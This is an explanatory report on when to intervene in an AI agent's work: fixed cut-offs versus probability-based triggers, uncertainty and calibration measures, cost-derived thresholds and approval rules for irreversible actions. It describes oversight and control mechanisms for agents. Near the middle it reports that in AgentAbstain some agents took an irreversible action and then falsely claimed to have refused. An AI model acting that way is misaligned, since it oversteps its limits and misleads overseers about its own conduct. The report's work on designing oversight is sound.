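# When to intervene in an AI agent's work: fixed cut-offs, rising probabilities and the cost to autonomy

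## What an intervention trigger is

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps. In each step, the model writes some reasoning, takes an action such as a web search or a line of code, and gets an observation back from its environment. The full sequence of steps on one task is a trajectory. An intervention is anything that enters the trajectory from outside the agent's own loop, as when a supervisor sends a hint, corrects a mistake, takes over for a while or withholds approval for an action. The trigger is the rule that determines at each step whether an intervention happens.

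A person watching the agent's screen applies such a rule without writing it down, but software needs an explicit one. The rule sits in the harness, the runtime layer around the model. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) places an agent's constraints, feedback loops and control points in this layer. The rule can fire every time the agent's uncertainty passes a cut-off, or it can fire at random, with a probability that rises with the uncertainty. Either way, each firing takes time and takes a decision away from the agent.

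Using people as supervisors in experiments is slow and expensive, so researchers often use a second model instead. A human-style intervention is the kind a supervisor would make, whether a person or a model writes it.

### An agent that counts films

*ExpSeek* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) prints two runs in which the same small agent is asked how many Universal Studios films have grossed over a billion dollars worldwide since 2020. The agent uses Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, and has one tool for searching the web and another for opening pages.

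In its first step, the agent ran a search. One snippet listed *The Super Mario Bros. Movie* and *Jurassic World Dominion* as Universal films that grossed over a billion dollars. Another listed billion-dollar films, including *Spider-Man: No Way Home*, without their distributors. In the second step, the agent tried to open a box-office site, but the page did not load. In the third, it ran nearly the same search again. In the fourth, it answered "three", counting the Spider-Man film even though Sony distributed it.

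A supervisor could have suggested another site after the failed page, sent a reminder to break the loop after the repeated search, or sent the answer back for checking at the end. In the second run, the intervention came after the repeated search. A larger model sent the agent a message that advised it to stop searching and open a page listing each film with its distributor, but didn't include the answer. The agent opened such a page, found two Universal films and answered "two".

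Two hand-picked runs show that the right moment to intervene is debatable, though they aren't evidence that guidance works in general. People find it hard to agree on a moment even with instructions. For *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (2026), three annotators marked whether someone should intervene at each of 56 actions in a coding agent's run. Under the rubric, intervention was supposed to be the exception, but one annotator flagged 53 of the 56 actions for clarification. The researchers discarded that pass and asked for a new one with a clearer brief.

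*Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues, 2026) records how people intervene when they have no rubric. Twenty people worked through 400 web tasks together with an agent. On the standard tasks, the agent took 7.1 steps on average and the human 1.6. People stepped in to correct errors and break loops, to enforce preferences, and to help with things the agent handled badly, such as drop-down menus and captchas. Preferences are hard for any automatic trigger to handle, because participants often left out a detail, such as the brand of toothpaste, until they saw the agent heading for the wrong one, and an agent can pick the wrong brand without being uncertain.

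### Signal, trigger, content and giver

An intervention system has four parts, which papers often test as one package:

- The signal is a score or label that the system computes at each step, for instance a measure of the agent's uncertainty.
- The trigger turns the signal into a decision to intervene or not.
- The content is what then enters the trajectory: a hint, a corrected action, a request for approval.
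- The giver is whoever supplies the content: a person, a stronger model, or a model simulating a user.

In the film example, the signal was the agent's own uncertainty, and the intervention was advice about sources from a much larger Qwen model. Zhang and colleagues describe this model as simulating a user, and the agent's standing instructions present such guidance as coming from the user.

The signal can come from outside the agent. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, use a separate critic model that predicts whether the run will fail. Interventions also differ in their content and in who gives them. Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *From Uncertainty to Action*, insert a single message into a run, produced in one of four ways. The agent's own model can reflect on its progress. A critic can inspect a copy of the environment and propose a corrected step,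 or stay silent if it finds nothing wrong. A stronger model can dictate the next action. An advisor can compare the run with a note on mistakes the agent made in earlier tasks. Li, Duan and colleagues point out that earlier methods reported gains for the trigger and the intervention together, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from good timing.

Reviews of the field make similar distinctions. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (Moghaddam and Alipour, 2026) separates the source of uncertainty, how it is estimated, the available interventions and the policy for choosing among them. Of the 50 works it reviews, nine learn the policy from data, six use rules or thresholds, and the rest fix a single intervention by design. A table in *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) classifies eight methods for agents by signal and control mechanism. Two trigger at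 a threshold and two learn a policy.

### Guidance and permission

Guidance gives the agent information or advice to help it succeed at its task, and the agent carries on. Permission makes an action wait until someone approves it, as when a coding agent asks before running a command. If permission is refused, the agent does not take the action.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) captures part of this difference in five levels named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. A consultant supplies feedback, preferences and general direction while the agent leads. The approver's role is less settled. In the *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), the approver gives a green light in specified risk scenarios, which is permission in the strict sense. In *Defining AI Agents* (2026), the approver steps in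 when the agent meets a blocker it cannot resolve alone. A missing password, for example, calls for help more than for consent.

Most experiments on the form of the trigger concern guidance. Zhang and colleagues count correct answers in their web tasks, Li and colleagues measure the change in task score, and *Last Step Matters* (2026) compares the accuracy of intervening during a run with that of restarting after it. *Calibration Is Not Control* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing permission, because its controller can also make the agent quit. Quitting scores zero, while continuing and failing scores below zero because each step carries a penalty, so the option to quit saves effort but does not protect anyone from a harmful action.

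Results on when to give an agent guidance therefore may not apply to when it should need permission. If a trigger misses a moment for a hint, at most one task is lost and the next step may offer another chance, but an action that skips approval may be impossible to undo. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) contrasts opening the wrong file, which is easy to undo, with sending an email to the wrong recipient. A hint that arrives only some of the time is tolerable, but an approval rule that applied only some of the time would let some payments through unapproved. An agent can also be entirely confident about a command that its owner would never have approved.

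### Hard and probabilistic triggers

With a hard trigger, the chance of an intervention jumps from 0 to 1 at a fixed cut-off. If the agent's uncertainty is measured from 0 to 1 and the cut-off is 0.5, the chance of an intervention is 0 below 0.5 and 1 above it. This form is also called deterministic because the same uncertainty always produces the same decision.

With a probabilistic trigger, the chance of intervention rises gradually instead of jumping from 0 to 1. Suppose the chance is 0 up to an uncertainty of 0.4, then rises steadily to 1 at 0.6 and stays there. The range between 0.4 and 0.6, where the chance is strictly between 0 and 1, is the trigger band. A step with uncertainty 0.45 is a quarter of the way across the band, so it has a one in four chance of triggering an intervention. ExpSeek uses a trigger of this shape. If the designer narrows the band to a single value, the trigger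 becomes a hard trigger.

The word "probability" can describe either the signal or the trigger. A rule that always intervenes when the estimated chance of failure exceeds 70% is a hard trigger, even though its signal is a probability. A probabilistic trigger uses a random draw to decide whether to intervene.

Either form can come with a cooldown, which blocks further interventions for a set number of steps after each one. The ExpSeek agents have a cooldown of one step. If their uncertainty stayed above the band throughout a run, they would receive guidance at every second step, even though the graph shows a chance of intervention of 1 at every step.

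### Autonomy and independence

Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without involvement from a user, who may be a human or another AI. They treat it as a choice developers make separately from the agent's capability, so even a very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. To compare triggers, this report measures autonomy as the share of decisions an agent takes without an intervention. In the five-step guided film run, one of the agent's five decisions followed a message, so its autonomy was 80%.

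The opposite measure is the intervention rate, the share of steps or of tasks in which someone or something intervenes. The two versions can differ widely. If an agent works through ten tasks of twenty steps each and receives one hint in each of five tasks, the rate is 2.5% of steps but 50% of tasks.

The number of interventions doesn't show how much each one affects the run. The reflection message of Li and colleagues enters the trajectory once but tells the agent to reflect in the same way before every later action, so one intervention shapes the rest of the run. A count can also understate a takeover by the user, so Guo and colleagues use several measures. Intervention frequency is the number of separate interventions divided by all actions. Intensity is the number of human steps divided by the number of agent steps. The handback rate is the share of interventions after which the agent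 acts again. If a user steps in once, late in the run, and finishes the job alone, the frequency is low, but the handback rate shows that the agent did not resume work.

Independence is a separate quantity that measures how well the agent performs once interventions are withdrawn. To measure it, a tester switches the trigger off, gives the agent new tasks and compares its score with that of an otherwise identical agent that never had help. If an intervention is only a message in the current context, and the agent has no lasting memory and its weights stay fixed, independence cannot change from one task to the next. It can change when interventions end up in training data or in notes that the agent reads later. High autonomy does not guarantee independence, because an agent may make 95% of its decisions alone and still fail most of its tasks without help on the other 5%.

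### Measuring the agent's uncertainty

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before each token it assigns a probability to every entry in its vocabulary. The entropy of that distribution is a measure of its spread: zero if one token has all the probability, higher if many tokens share it. For the token at position i,

H(i) = −Σ P(v) log P(v),

where the sum runs over all vocabulary entries v. Step entropy is the average of H(i) over all the tokens that the agent writes in one step.

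For example, a step might have two tokens. At the first position, the model gives two candidates a probability of 0.5 each, so the entropy, using natural logarithms, is 0.693. At the second, it gives one candidate 0.9 and another 0.1, so the entropy is −(0.9 log 0.9 + 0.1 log 0.1), or 0.325. The step entropy is the average of the two, 0.509.

Perplexity uses only the probabilities of the tokens the model wrote. It is the exponential of their average negative logarithm, and a value of 1 means complete certainty. If the model wrote a token with probability 0.5 and then one with probability 0.9, the perplexity is 1.49. If the model instead wrote the unlikely second token, with probability 0.1, the perplexity rises to 4.47, while the step entropy stays at 0.509 because the distributions are the same.

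A third signal comes from asking the model whether its own answer is true. The prompt contains the question and the model's proposed answer, and the score is the probability the model gives to the word "True", usually written P(True). One can also divide this by the combined probability of "True" and "False", so that 0.6 for "True" and 0.2 for "False" give a score of 0.75.

These three signals need access to token probabilities, so Li and colleagues ran their agents on open-weight models and computed 14 such scores at every step. Two further signals need only the text the model returns. The simpler one is confidence stated in words, such as "I am 90% sure". It takes very little computation, but Lin and colleagues report that models tend to give high, round numbers. In their own experiments, on four models and runs of up to 50 steps, the agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat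 a baseline that used only the step number.

The other is disagreement between samples. If the film agent is asked for its answer five times, it might return "2", "two", "two films", "3" and "three". These five strings form two groups by meaning, and the larger group holds 60% of the answers. Semantic entropy is the entropy over such groups, here 0.673. Grouping is harder when the samples are actions. Lin and colleagues note that two different database queries may return the same result. The same call may also return different results once the environment has changed.

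| Signal | Access | Cost at each step |
|---|---|---|
| Step entropy | Token probabilities | No extra run |
| Perplexity | Token probabilities | No extra run |
| P(True) | Token probabilities | One short extra query |
| Confidence in words | Text only | A few extra tokens |
| Disagreement between samples | Text only | Several full generations |

None of these numbers shows where the uncertainty comes from, a central concern of the taxonomy that Lin and colleagues published in August 2026. The taxonomy sorts a core of 120 papers by the source of the uncertainty, the family of methods that estimate or use it, and the stage of the agent's work, such as planning, tool use, retrieval or memory. Five of the method families come from research on single answers: stated confidence, sampling, token probabilities, methods with statistical coverage guarantees, and disagreement between several versions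 of a model. Three are specific to agents: combining step scores along a trajectory, using uncertainty to stop or hand over, and training the model with it. A ninth group contains work that introduces no method.

The source axis matters most for a trigger, because the source determines what the intervention should contain. An ambiguous request calls for a question to the user, while missing knowledge calls for a search or a handover. Unreliable tools call for a second check, and errors that have built up from earlier steps call for replanning or rolling back. The fifth source arises only when several agents talk to each other and one adopts another's false certainty, which requires someone to arbitrate. The film agent met at least two of the five when a page failed to load and it lacked a fact about distributors. A single entropy value cannot distinguish between the sources, so even when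 a trigger works well, whoever gives the intervention still has to find out what is wrong.

### Calibration

A risk score is calibrated when events scored at probability x happen a fraction x of the time. An agent that reports 90% confidence on each of 100 steps but gets 70 right is overconfident by 20 percentage points. The usual summary, expected calibration error, groups predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its number of predictions.

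Temperature scaling, one of the standard repairs, divides the model's raw scores by a constant, the temperature, before they become probabilities. For a yes-or-no prediction, the raw score is the logarithm of the odds. At 90% the odds are 9 to 1 and the logarithm is 2.20; at 70% the logarithm is 0.85. A temperature of about 2.6 therefore turns 90% into 70%. It also turns 99% into 85% and 60% into 54%. One picks the temperature that best fits a set of held-out examples, then applies it to every new score.

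The rescaling changes every score but keeps their order, so calibration alone changes very little for a hard trigger. "Intervene when confidence is below 80%" becomes "intervene when it is below 63%", and the rule selects exactly the same steps. Zhang and colleagues prove this in general in *Calibration Is Not Control* and test it with a closely related method, Platt scaling, which cut the calibration error of a confidence score from 0.463 to 0.006 but left the quality of the intervention decisions unchanged. Calibration does let people read a hard trigger's cut-off as a real frequency. A probabilistic trigger is more sensitive to calibration because its chance of firing depends on how far into the band a score lies. A rescaling that stretches some parts of the scale more than others changes those chances, even if the ends of the band move with it.

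Confidence scores can also be calibrated without being informative. If an agent gets 70% of its steps right and reports 70% confidence on every step, it is perfectly calibrated, but a trigger based on that confidence can't be used to separate the correct steps from the incorrect ones.

A further difficulty for agents is that confidence can be well calibrated at each step but not for the whole task. Lin and colleagues show this with a task that succeeds only if both of its steps do, where one coin toss decides both steps. Each step succeeds half the time, so a confidence of 50% per step is exactly right, and multiplying the two gives 25% for the task. But the true figure is 50% if both steps succeed only on heads, and zero if the first succeeds only on heads and the second only on tails. Their measurements on real runs also show that averaging over all stages of a run can hide overconfidence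 that appears only late in it.

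## How to set a fixed cut-off

A hard trigger needs one number, its cut-off. A designer can derive it from the benefits and drawbacks of an intervention, or tune it on trial runs until the trigger fires at a chosen rate or the agent reaches a chosen success rate.

### Deriving the cut-off from costs

Let q be the probability that the agent fails its task if nobody intervenes. An intervention can rescue a run that would have failed, which happens with probability g, or break a run that would have succeeded, which happens with probability h. It also takes time and attention. Call that cost c and express it in units of task success, so that c = 0.05 makes twenty interventions as costly as one failed task. Intervening is worthwhile when

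qg − (1 − q)h − c > 0.

Solving for q gives the cut-off:

q* = (h + c) / (g + h).

With g = 0.5, h = 0.1 and c = 0.05, q* is 0.15 / 0.6 = 0.25, so the trigger should fire when the agent is more than 25% likely to fail. Intervening in 100 runs with a 40% risk of failure rescues 20 of the 40 that would fail and breaks 6 of the 60 that would succeed. The overhead of intervening is equivalent to losing another 5 tasks, which leaves a net gain of 9. At a 10% risk, intervening in 100 runs rescues 5, breaks 9 and has the same overhead, for a net loss of 9.

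Even with c = 0, the formula gives a cut-off of about 17% in this example. If c is larger than g, q* exceeds 1 and the trigger should never fire. A designer can estimate the recovery rate g and the disruption rate h in a pilot that runs the same tasks with and without interventions.

The formula treats g and h as constants, but they can change during a run. Advice that might save the agent with fifteen steps left may come too late with one step left, even if q is identical. Lin and colleagues describe this as a difference in recoverability between two histories with equal risk. They focus on the intervention advantage, which is the gain in utility from intervening now rather than continuing. A cut-off on q works as a shortcut to this quantity as long as g and h stay roughly the same.

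The formula also compares intervening now with never intervening, although a supervisor can often wait and intervene later. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models an agent that lacks a piece of information and can either search for it or ask a busy person. The best policy is still a fixed cut-off, set as a number of failed searches, and it rises with the penalty for asking. If the penalty is 1.5 or less in the model's units, the agent should ask at once. It should ask after one failed search if the penalty is 3, after three if it is 8, and after six if it is 60.

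### Chow's rule

In 1970, the engineer C. K. Chow published a rule for when a pattern-recognition system should reject a case, or decline to classify it. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, survey the field that grew out of this idea, in which models can leave uncertain cases to a human expert. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the rule for two classes. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and c for a rejection, the system should answer only when the likelier class has a probability above 1 − c. With c = 0.2, it answers whenever that probability is above 80%, whether it is 88% or 96%.

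This is the formula for q* with g = 1 and h = 0, meaning the expert always corrects a wrong answer and never spoils a right one. In that case q* equals c, and "answer when confidence is above 1 − c" is the same rule as "intervene when the risk of failure is above c". The cost can also vary from case to case, as in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023), so a system could use a higher cut-off at night, when asking someone means waking them.

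*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) applies the same reasoning to language models that can act on their own prediction or pass the decision to a person. If an error costs four times as much as the person's time, the model should act only when it is at least 75% likely to be right. The paper proves that no other cut-off has a lower expected cost, provided the probabilities are calibrated.

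They also tested whether models follow this rule when given the necessary numbers. For each decision, the prompt stated how accurate a simple statistical predictor was in similar cases. Qwen3.5-9B made the lower-cost choice 62% of the time. Adding the cost ratio to the prompt raised this only to 64%, but adding extended reasoning as well raised it to 79%. After fine-tuning on worked examples of the calculation, the model chose correctly every time except in one exact tie. Without the accuracy figure, the fine-tuned model fell to about 84% because it made up its own estimates. Estimating the risk is the hard part, since a line of code in the harness can compare the estimate with the cut-off.

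### When the stakes grow

So far, a failed task has always cost one unit. If the task becomes s times as valuable, a rescue gains s times as much and a breakage loses s times as much, while the cost of interrupting stays at c. The cut-off becomes

q* = (h + c/s) / (g + h).

Guidance can mislead an agent that was on the right track, so its h is above zero. For a pure approval step, h is close to zero, because a reviewer who approves a command leaves it unchanged. The table uses g = 0.5 and c = 0.05 for both.

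| Stakes (s) | Cut-off for guidance (h = 0.1) | Cut-off for approval (h = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 10% |
| 10 | 17.5% | 1% |
| 100 | 16.8% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 16.7% | 0.01% |

As the stakes rise, the cut-off for guidance levels off at h / (g + h), because bad advice also does more damage. The cut-off for approval keeps falling towards zero. No uncertainty score for a language model can reliably distinguish a risk of 0.01% from one of 0.02%, so the sensible rule at high stakes is to ignore the estimate and always ask before an irreversible action. In practice, h for approval is slightly above zero because reviewers sometimes refuse good actions, and g can fall if people get so many requests that they stop reading them.

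*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) combines this rule with an ordinary cut-off. The agent must escalate if its estimated chance of success is too low, if the action is irreversible, or if the action would exceed a spending limit. Even a confident agent therefore needs approval to delete files.

*CATWAY* (2026) derives separate limits from a table of penalties, for a robot that can execute an instruction, ask about it or refuse. If an instruction can only be clear or ambiguous, the robot should execute it only when the chance of ambiguity is below one in six. If it can only be clear or unsafe, the chance that it is unsafe must be below one in nineteen for the robot to execute it.

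Papers disagree on whether permission belongs in such a calculation. The controller in *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) scores each possible move by its expected utility and subtracts a penalty for the probability that an irreversible action goes through without the required authorization. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) argues that a penalty is not enough, because a large enough benefit would outweigh it. Its rule bars an agent from acting on the outside world while authorization is unknown, but still lets the agent ask for it. The table above favours the strict rule when the stakes are high, because the larger the possible loss, the more the decision depends on a very small probability that nobody can estimate well.

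The approval step also has to come before the action and be outside the agent's control. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tests agents on pairs of nearly identical tasks, one they should carry out and one with a flaw that should stop them. In some of the flawed tasks, agents took an irreversible action and then claimed to have refused.

Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Regulated Process Automation*, propose using both risk categories and uncertainty to decide when a person checks an agent's work in drug manufacturing quality management. A task's risk category determines whether a person must approve it. For example, an agent may draft the first summary of a production fault alone, but a person must confirm a severity rating that triggers a mandatory report to the authorities. High uncertainty can add a human check to a task whose category doesn't require one.

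### Tuning to a budget

A designer who has no estimates of g, h and c can decide how often the trigger may fire and find the cut-off that produces this rate. *ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2026) does this for an agent that runs on a small model and can defer individual decisions to a larger one. At each step, the small model writes its reasoning and proposes an action. If the perplexity of the action's tokens is above the cut-off, the larger model reasons from scratch and its action replaces the proposed one.

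The researchers chose to measure perplexity on the action's tokens after a test on 2,411 steps that GPT-5.2 had labelled as correct or incorrect. A randomly chosen incorrect step had a higher perplexity than a randomly chosen correct one 68% of the time when they measured the action, and 62% when they measured the reasoning. Even the better signal is weak, since chance would give 50%.

To tune the cut-off, they ran the small model alone on 100 tasks and set a target of five calls to the larger model per task. Every perplexity value in those runs was a candidate, and they picked the one that would have brought the average number of calls closest to five. As a baseline, they tested random deferral, with the same chance of calling the larger model at every step and the same target.

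The table shows success rates with Qwen3-80B as the small model. ALFWorld is a text simulation of household chores, and in MiniGrid the agent has to find a key and open a door.

| Environment and larger model | Small model alone | Random deferral | Perplexity cut-off | Larger model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, GPT-5.2 | 68.3% | 77.0% | 80.8% | 78.3% |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3-480B | 68.3% | 76.0% | 79.0% | 79.3% |
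| MiniGrid, GPT-5.2 | 85.5% | 93.0% | 95.0% | 99.0% |
| MiniGrid, Qwen3-235B | 85.5% | 90.0% | 94.0% | 92.5% |

On ALFWorld, the combination with GPT-5.2 matched GPT-5.2 alone with about 15% of its calls. With Qwen3-480B, the combination cost $15.39 for all 400 tasks, against $52.44 for Qwen3-480B alone. But most of the improvement came from calling a larger model at all. With GPT-5.2 on ALFWorld, random deferral accounted for 8.7 of the 12.5 percentage points gained. The remaining 3.8 points are only slightly more than the combined standard error of the two scores, although the cut-off beat random deferral in all four comparisons.

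The trigger also led to only 3.6 calls per task instead of the target of five. Piatrashyn and colleagues point out that the larger model never stepped in during the tuning runs, whereas in the real test its actions changed the situations the small model met afterwards. Random deferral, which ignores perplexity, also led to only 3.7 calls, so shorter runs probably explain part of the gap.

A budget implies how bad the designer considers an intervention compared with a failed task. Suppose a budget of five calls per task corresponds to a cut-off at a failure risk of 40%. With g = 0.5 and h = 0.1, the cost formula gives that cut-off only if c = 0.14, which treats about seven interventions as being as bad as one failed task. If that seems to overstate the harm of an intervention, the budget is too small. A designer can also limit the number of runs that interventions break, instead of the number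 of interventions.

*LEASH* (Wang, Oh and colleagues, 2026) uses a budget for agents that operate a desktop computer. Its risk score compares the small model's internal activations with those from the model's past successes and failures. When the score exceeds the cut-off, Claude Opus 5 takes over for the rest of the task. With Qwen3.5-35B-A3B as the small model, the system handed over 64% of tasks and completed 73.7% overall. The completion rate was 61.7% when the same number of tasks were handed over at random, and 72.9% for Opus 5 alone. About half of the lead over random selection comes from a further check on Opus 5 after the handover, without which the system completed 67.9%.

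Wang and colleagues set the cut-off for use during a run from the highest score in each trial run, because a single crossing is enough for a handover. Setting it from the scores of individual steps would lead to far too many handovers. If 5% of steps score above the cut-off and the steps are independent, a 20-step run has a 64% chance of crossing it at least once.

### Tuning to a success rate

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, start from the success rate the user wants. Their system, KnowNo, is an early example of using a statistical rule to decide when a language model asks for help. In one scenario, a person tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but the counter has both a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on it. The language model writes four possible next steps, and the system adds a fifth option for anything not listed. The model gives each option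 a probability, and the system discards all options below a cut-off. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out, and otherwise it asks the person for help.

The cut-off comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a model's scores into sets of answers with a known chance of containing the right one. The researchers collected 400 example scenarios, marked the right option in each and noted the probability the model had given it. For a success rate of 85%, the basic method ranks these probabilities from highest to lowest and takes the 341st as the cut-off, because 401 × 0.85 rounds up to 341. If the cut-off is 0.3 and the model gives the plastic bowl 0.55 and the metal bowl 0.35, both options meet it and the robot asks which one to use. The researchers then adjust the cut-off slightly so that the 85% guarantee holds for 99% of the example sets they might have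 collected.

The cut-off guarantees that the system keeps the right option in at least 85% of new scenarios, even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated. A worse model meets this guarantee by leaving more options open. In a kitchen test, KnowNo asked for help in 67% of cases with Google's PaLM-2L and in 86% with OpenAI's older GPT-3.5, which was biased towards certain answer letters.

For tasks with several steps, the method ranks each example by the lowest probability that any of its right steps received, so the guarantee covers the whole task. It has limits, however:

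- It holds on average over scenarios like the examples, and a particular scenario can be much riskier.
- The person must always answer correctly.
- The text must describe the objects correctly, and the robot must be able to carry out the chosen step. In the kitchen, the plan was right in 87% of cases, above the target of 85%, but the robot completed the task in only 76%.
- It puts no limit on the number of questions. When a robot arm sorted food with a target of 75%, it asked in 92% of trials and at 58% of steps.

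A success target also treats all failures equally. Putting a metal bowl in the microwave counts the same toward the permitted 15% failure rate as putting a block in the wrong place, so a success target cannot replace an approval rule where some mistakes are dangerous.

### The case for a hard trigger

When risk estimates are calibrated and g, h and c are known, no other trigger based on the same estimate does better than a fixed cut-off at q*. The expected gain from intervening is q(g + h) − h − c, which is negative below q* and positive above it. A trigger that sometimes intervenes below q* or fails to intervene above it, whether at random or by rule, therefore does worse on average.

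A similar result holds when the number of handovers is fixed. Wang and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions about their score, that handing over the highest-scoring tasks at the start catches more of the small model's failures than any other rule using the same score data. This gives the highest success rate only if a handover helps more as the score rises. They note that this condition can fail when both models struggle with the same tasks, because the highest-scoring tasks are then the ones neither model can complete.

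Hard triggers are also repeatable. If an engineer replays a recorded run, the trigger fires at the same steps unless the signal or the cut-off has changed. This makes faults easier to find and versions of a system easier to compare.

Auditing is simple for the same reason. An auditor can trace every decision, including decisions not to intervene, from a log of the score and the cut-off. In the drug-manufacturing processes that Rombach and colleagues describe, the company needs a complete, tamper-proof record of each case. An inspector can check a reason such as "the risk was 31% and the limit is 25%" against that record without knowing the result of a random draw.

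### Errors around the cut-off

In practice, risk estimates contain errors, so the cut-off is not guaranteed to be optimal. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed this for Chow's rule and proposed separate cut-offs for different classes.

A hard trigger with a cut-off of 25% fires at a risk of 26% but not at 24%, so an error of two percentage points can reverse the decision. One such reversal does little harm, because the expected gain from intervening is almost zero near the cut-off. With the values used above, it is only 0.006 of a task at a risk of 26%.

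The loss grows faster than the error in the estimate. Suppose the true risks are spread evenly between 0 and 100% and the estimate is always 10 points too low. The trigger then misses every step with a risk between 25% and 35%, for an average loss of 0.003 of a task per step. If the estimate is 30 points too low, the loss is 0.027, nine times as much. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove more generally that a constant bias in either direction raises the expected loss, and that a larger bias raises it further.

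They also found biases of this size in eight models' estimates of their own accuracy, which they inferred from the models' behaviour. GPT-5-mini seemed well calibrated on average, estimating its accuracy at 80% when it was actually 78%. But it underestimated itself by up to 38 points on loan applications and overestimated itself by up to 27 points on toxic comments. Correcting the model's average would leave both errors in place, so a designer has to check calibration separately for each kind of task.

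The values of g and h are uncertain too. If g is 0.3 instead of 0.5, the right cut-off rises from 25% to 37.5%. If h is 0.2 instead of 0.1, it rises to about 36%. A pilot with 50 failing runs leaves a standard error of about 0.07 on g, so a cut-off is rarely precise to the nearest percentage point.

### Signals that only rise

A fixed cut-off works poorly if the signal doesn't fall again once a problem is over. Some signals, such as the number of errors so far, can't fall, and others tend to climb in bad runs. In ReDAct's failing ALFWorld runs, the small model became more uncertain as it continued with a wrong approach, so the calls to the larger model came mostly late in the run.

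*The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* shows an extreme case. The study fed five recorded runs of a coding agent into a simulation of human emotions, which raised a "frustration" score between 0 and 1 when actions went badly. One trigger fired whenever frustration was at least 0.7, and two others used similar cut-offs on related scores. In every run, frustration passed 0.7 somewhere between the 12th and the 21st action and stayed above it until the end. Raising or lowering the cut-off would have changed when this constant alarm started. Across the five runs, the triggers fired on 39–83% of all actions.

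Manvendra Modgil originally concluded from the study that agents show no sign of recovery after setbacks, but has since corrected this in an erratum. Frustration was supposed to decay over time, but the software always passed a time step of zero, so the decay never ran. The part of the system that turned actions into emotional signals also had no way to register recovery. None of the 221 signals it produced could lower frustration, even though the agent's text contained recovery-like phrases at 21 of 218 steps. The saturation is therefore not evidence about agents. The firing rates still correctly describe how a hard trigger responds to a signal that can only rise.

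Modgil (2026, *Bistable by Construction*) then switched the decay on and replayed 20 runs with different pauses between actions. With pauses of one second or less, the alarm was still constant in all 20 runs. With pauses of 60 seconds, frustration decayed so much between actions that it reached the cut-off in only one run. The agent's behaviour and the cut-off were the same in both cases. A designer who uses a signal that decays with clock time therefore has to know how fast the agent works, and recheck the cut-off when the agent moves to a slower model or has to wait for approvals.

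A cooldown only makes a constant alarm fire less often. It is better to fire when the signal rises through the cut-off, and then block further firing until the signal has dropped below a second, lower value. With a cut-off of 0.7 and a lower value of 0.5, this trigger fired zero to three times per run in every condition Modgil tested. In one live run of 32 actions, frustration was above the cut-off at 25 actions, but the trigger fired once. This is still a hard trigger, because the same sequence of scores always leads to the same decisions.

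A cut-off that fires less often can still fire at the wrong moment, and people disagree about what the right moment is. In the final labels of the Saturation Trap study, the three annotators flagged 8, 6 and 15 of the run's 56 actions, and all three never flagged the same action. Krippendorff's alpha for where they placed their flags was 0.047, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Values below 0.667 are usually considered too low even for tentative conclusions. One run and three people are too few to show how much supervisors disagree in general, but a cut-off tuned to match one of these annotators would have fitted the other two badly. Whether the task succeeds is a safer target for tuning.

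## How to set a probability that rises with uncertainty

A probabilistic trigger needs two uncertainty thresholds, one above which it may fire and a higher one above which it always fires. ExpSeek, the system that guided the film-counting agent, derives both from examples of right and wrong steps. Zhang and colleagues built it for web-search agents that run on Qwen3-8B or the larger Qwen3-32B, and they set the thresholds separately for each model.

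### Labelling right and wrong steps

The examples come from 170 questions in WebWalkerQA, a benchmark that makes agents click through websites to find an answer. The agent tried each question five times. If it succeeded in some attempts and failed in others, the researchers paired a successful run with a failed one and gave both to a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, together with the correct answer. The larger model marked each step of the failed run as right or wrong. For each wrong step, it noted what the agent had done, why that was a mistake and what advice would have helped. In one case, the agent relied on search snippets when it had to find out which African countries had taken part in a trade fair under a particular theme. The advice was to open the fair's official website.

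A step counts as wrong only if the larger model marked it as wrong in a failed run. All other steps count as right. The researchers separated answer steps, in which the agent gives its final answer, from the process steps before them. For the smaller agent, the larger model wrote 196 notes on process steps and 190 on answer steps. Since it wrote one note per mistake, the trigger is probably based on about 200 wrong steps of each kind.

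Some of these labels are almost certainly wrong. A successful run can contain a pointless search that a later step made up for, and the labelling prompt requires at least one mistake in every failed run. Models also often fail to locate mistakes. The best configuration of *FALAT* (2026), a method for tracing failures in agent runs, finds the exact step in 46.0% of algorithm-generated runs and 29.1% of hand-crafted ones. ExpSeek's labelling model has the correct answer and a successful run for comparison, which should help.

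Labelling errors that mostly go in one direction shift the trigger. If the labelling model misses one mistake in five, it labels half of the steps at a given entropy "wrong" only when 62.5% of them are wrong. The trigger then starts firing too late.

### Fitting the boundary

ExpSeek turns the labels into an error estimate with logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve to yes-or-no data:

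P(wrong) = 1 / (1 + e^−(wH + b)).

H is the step entropy, and w and b are the slope and offset that best fit the labels. The boundary is the entropy at which a step is as likely to be wrong as right, which is where wH + b = 0, or H = −b/w. For example, the invented values w = 5 and b = −1.8 put the boundary at 0.36. A step with entropy 0.26 has a 38% chance of being wrong, and a step with entropy 0.46 has a 62% chance.

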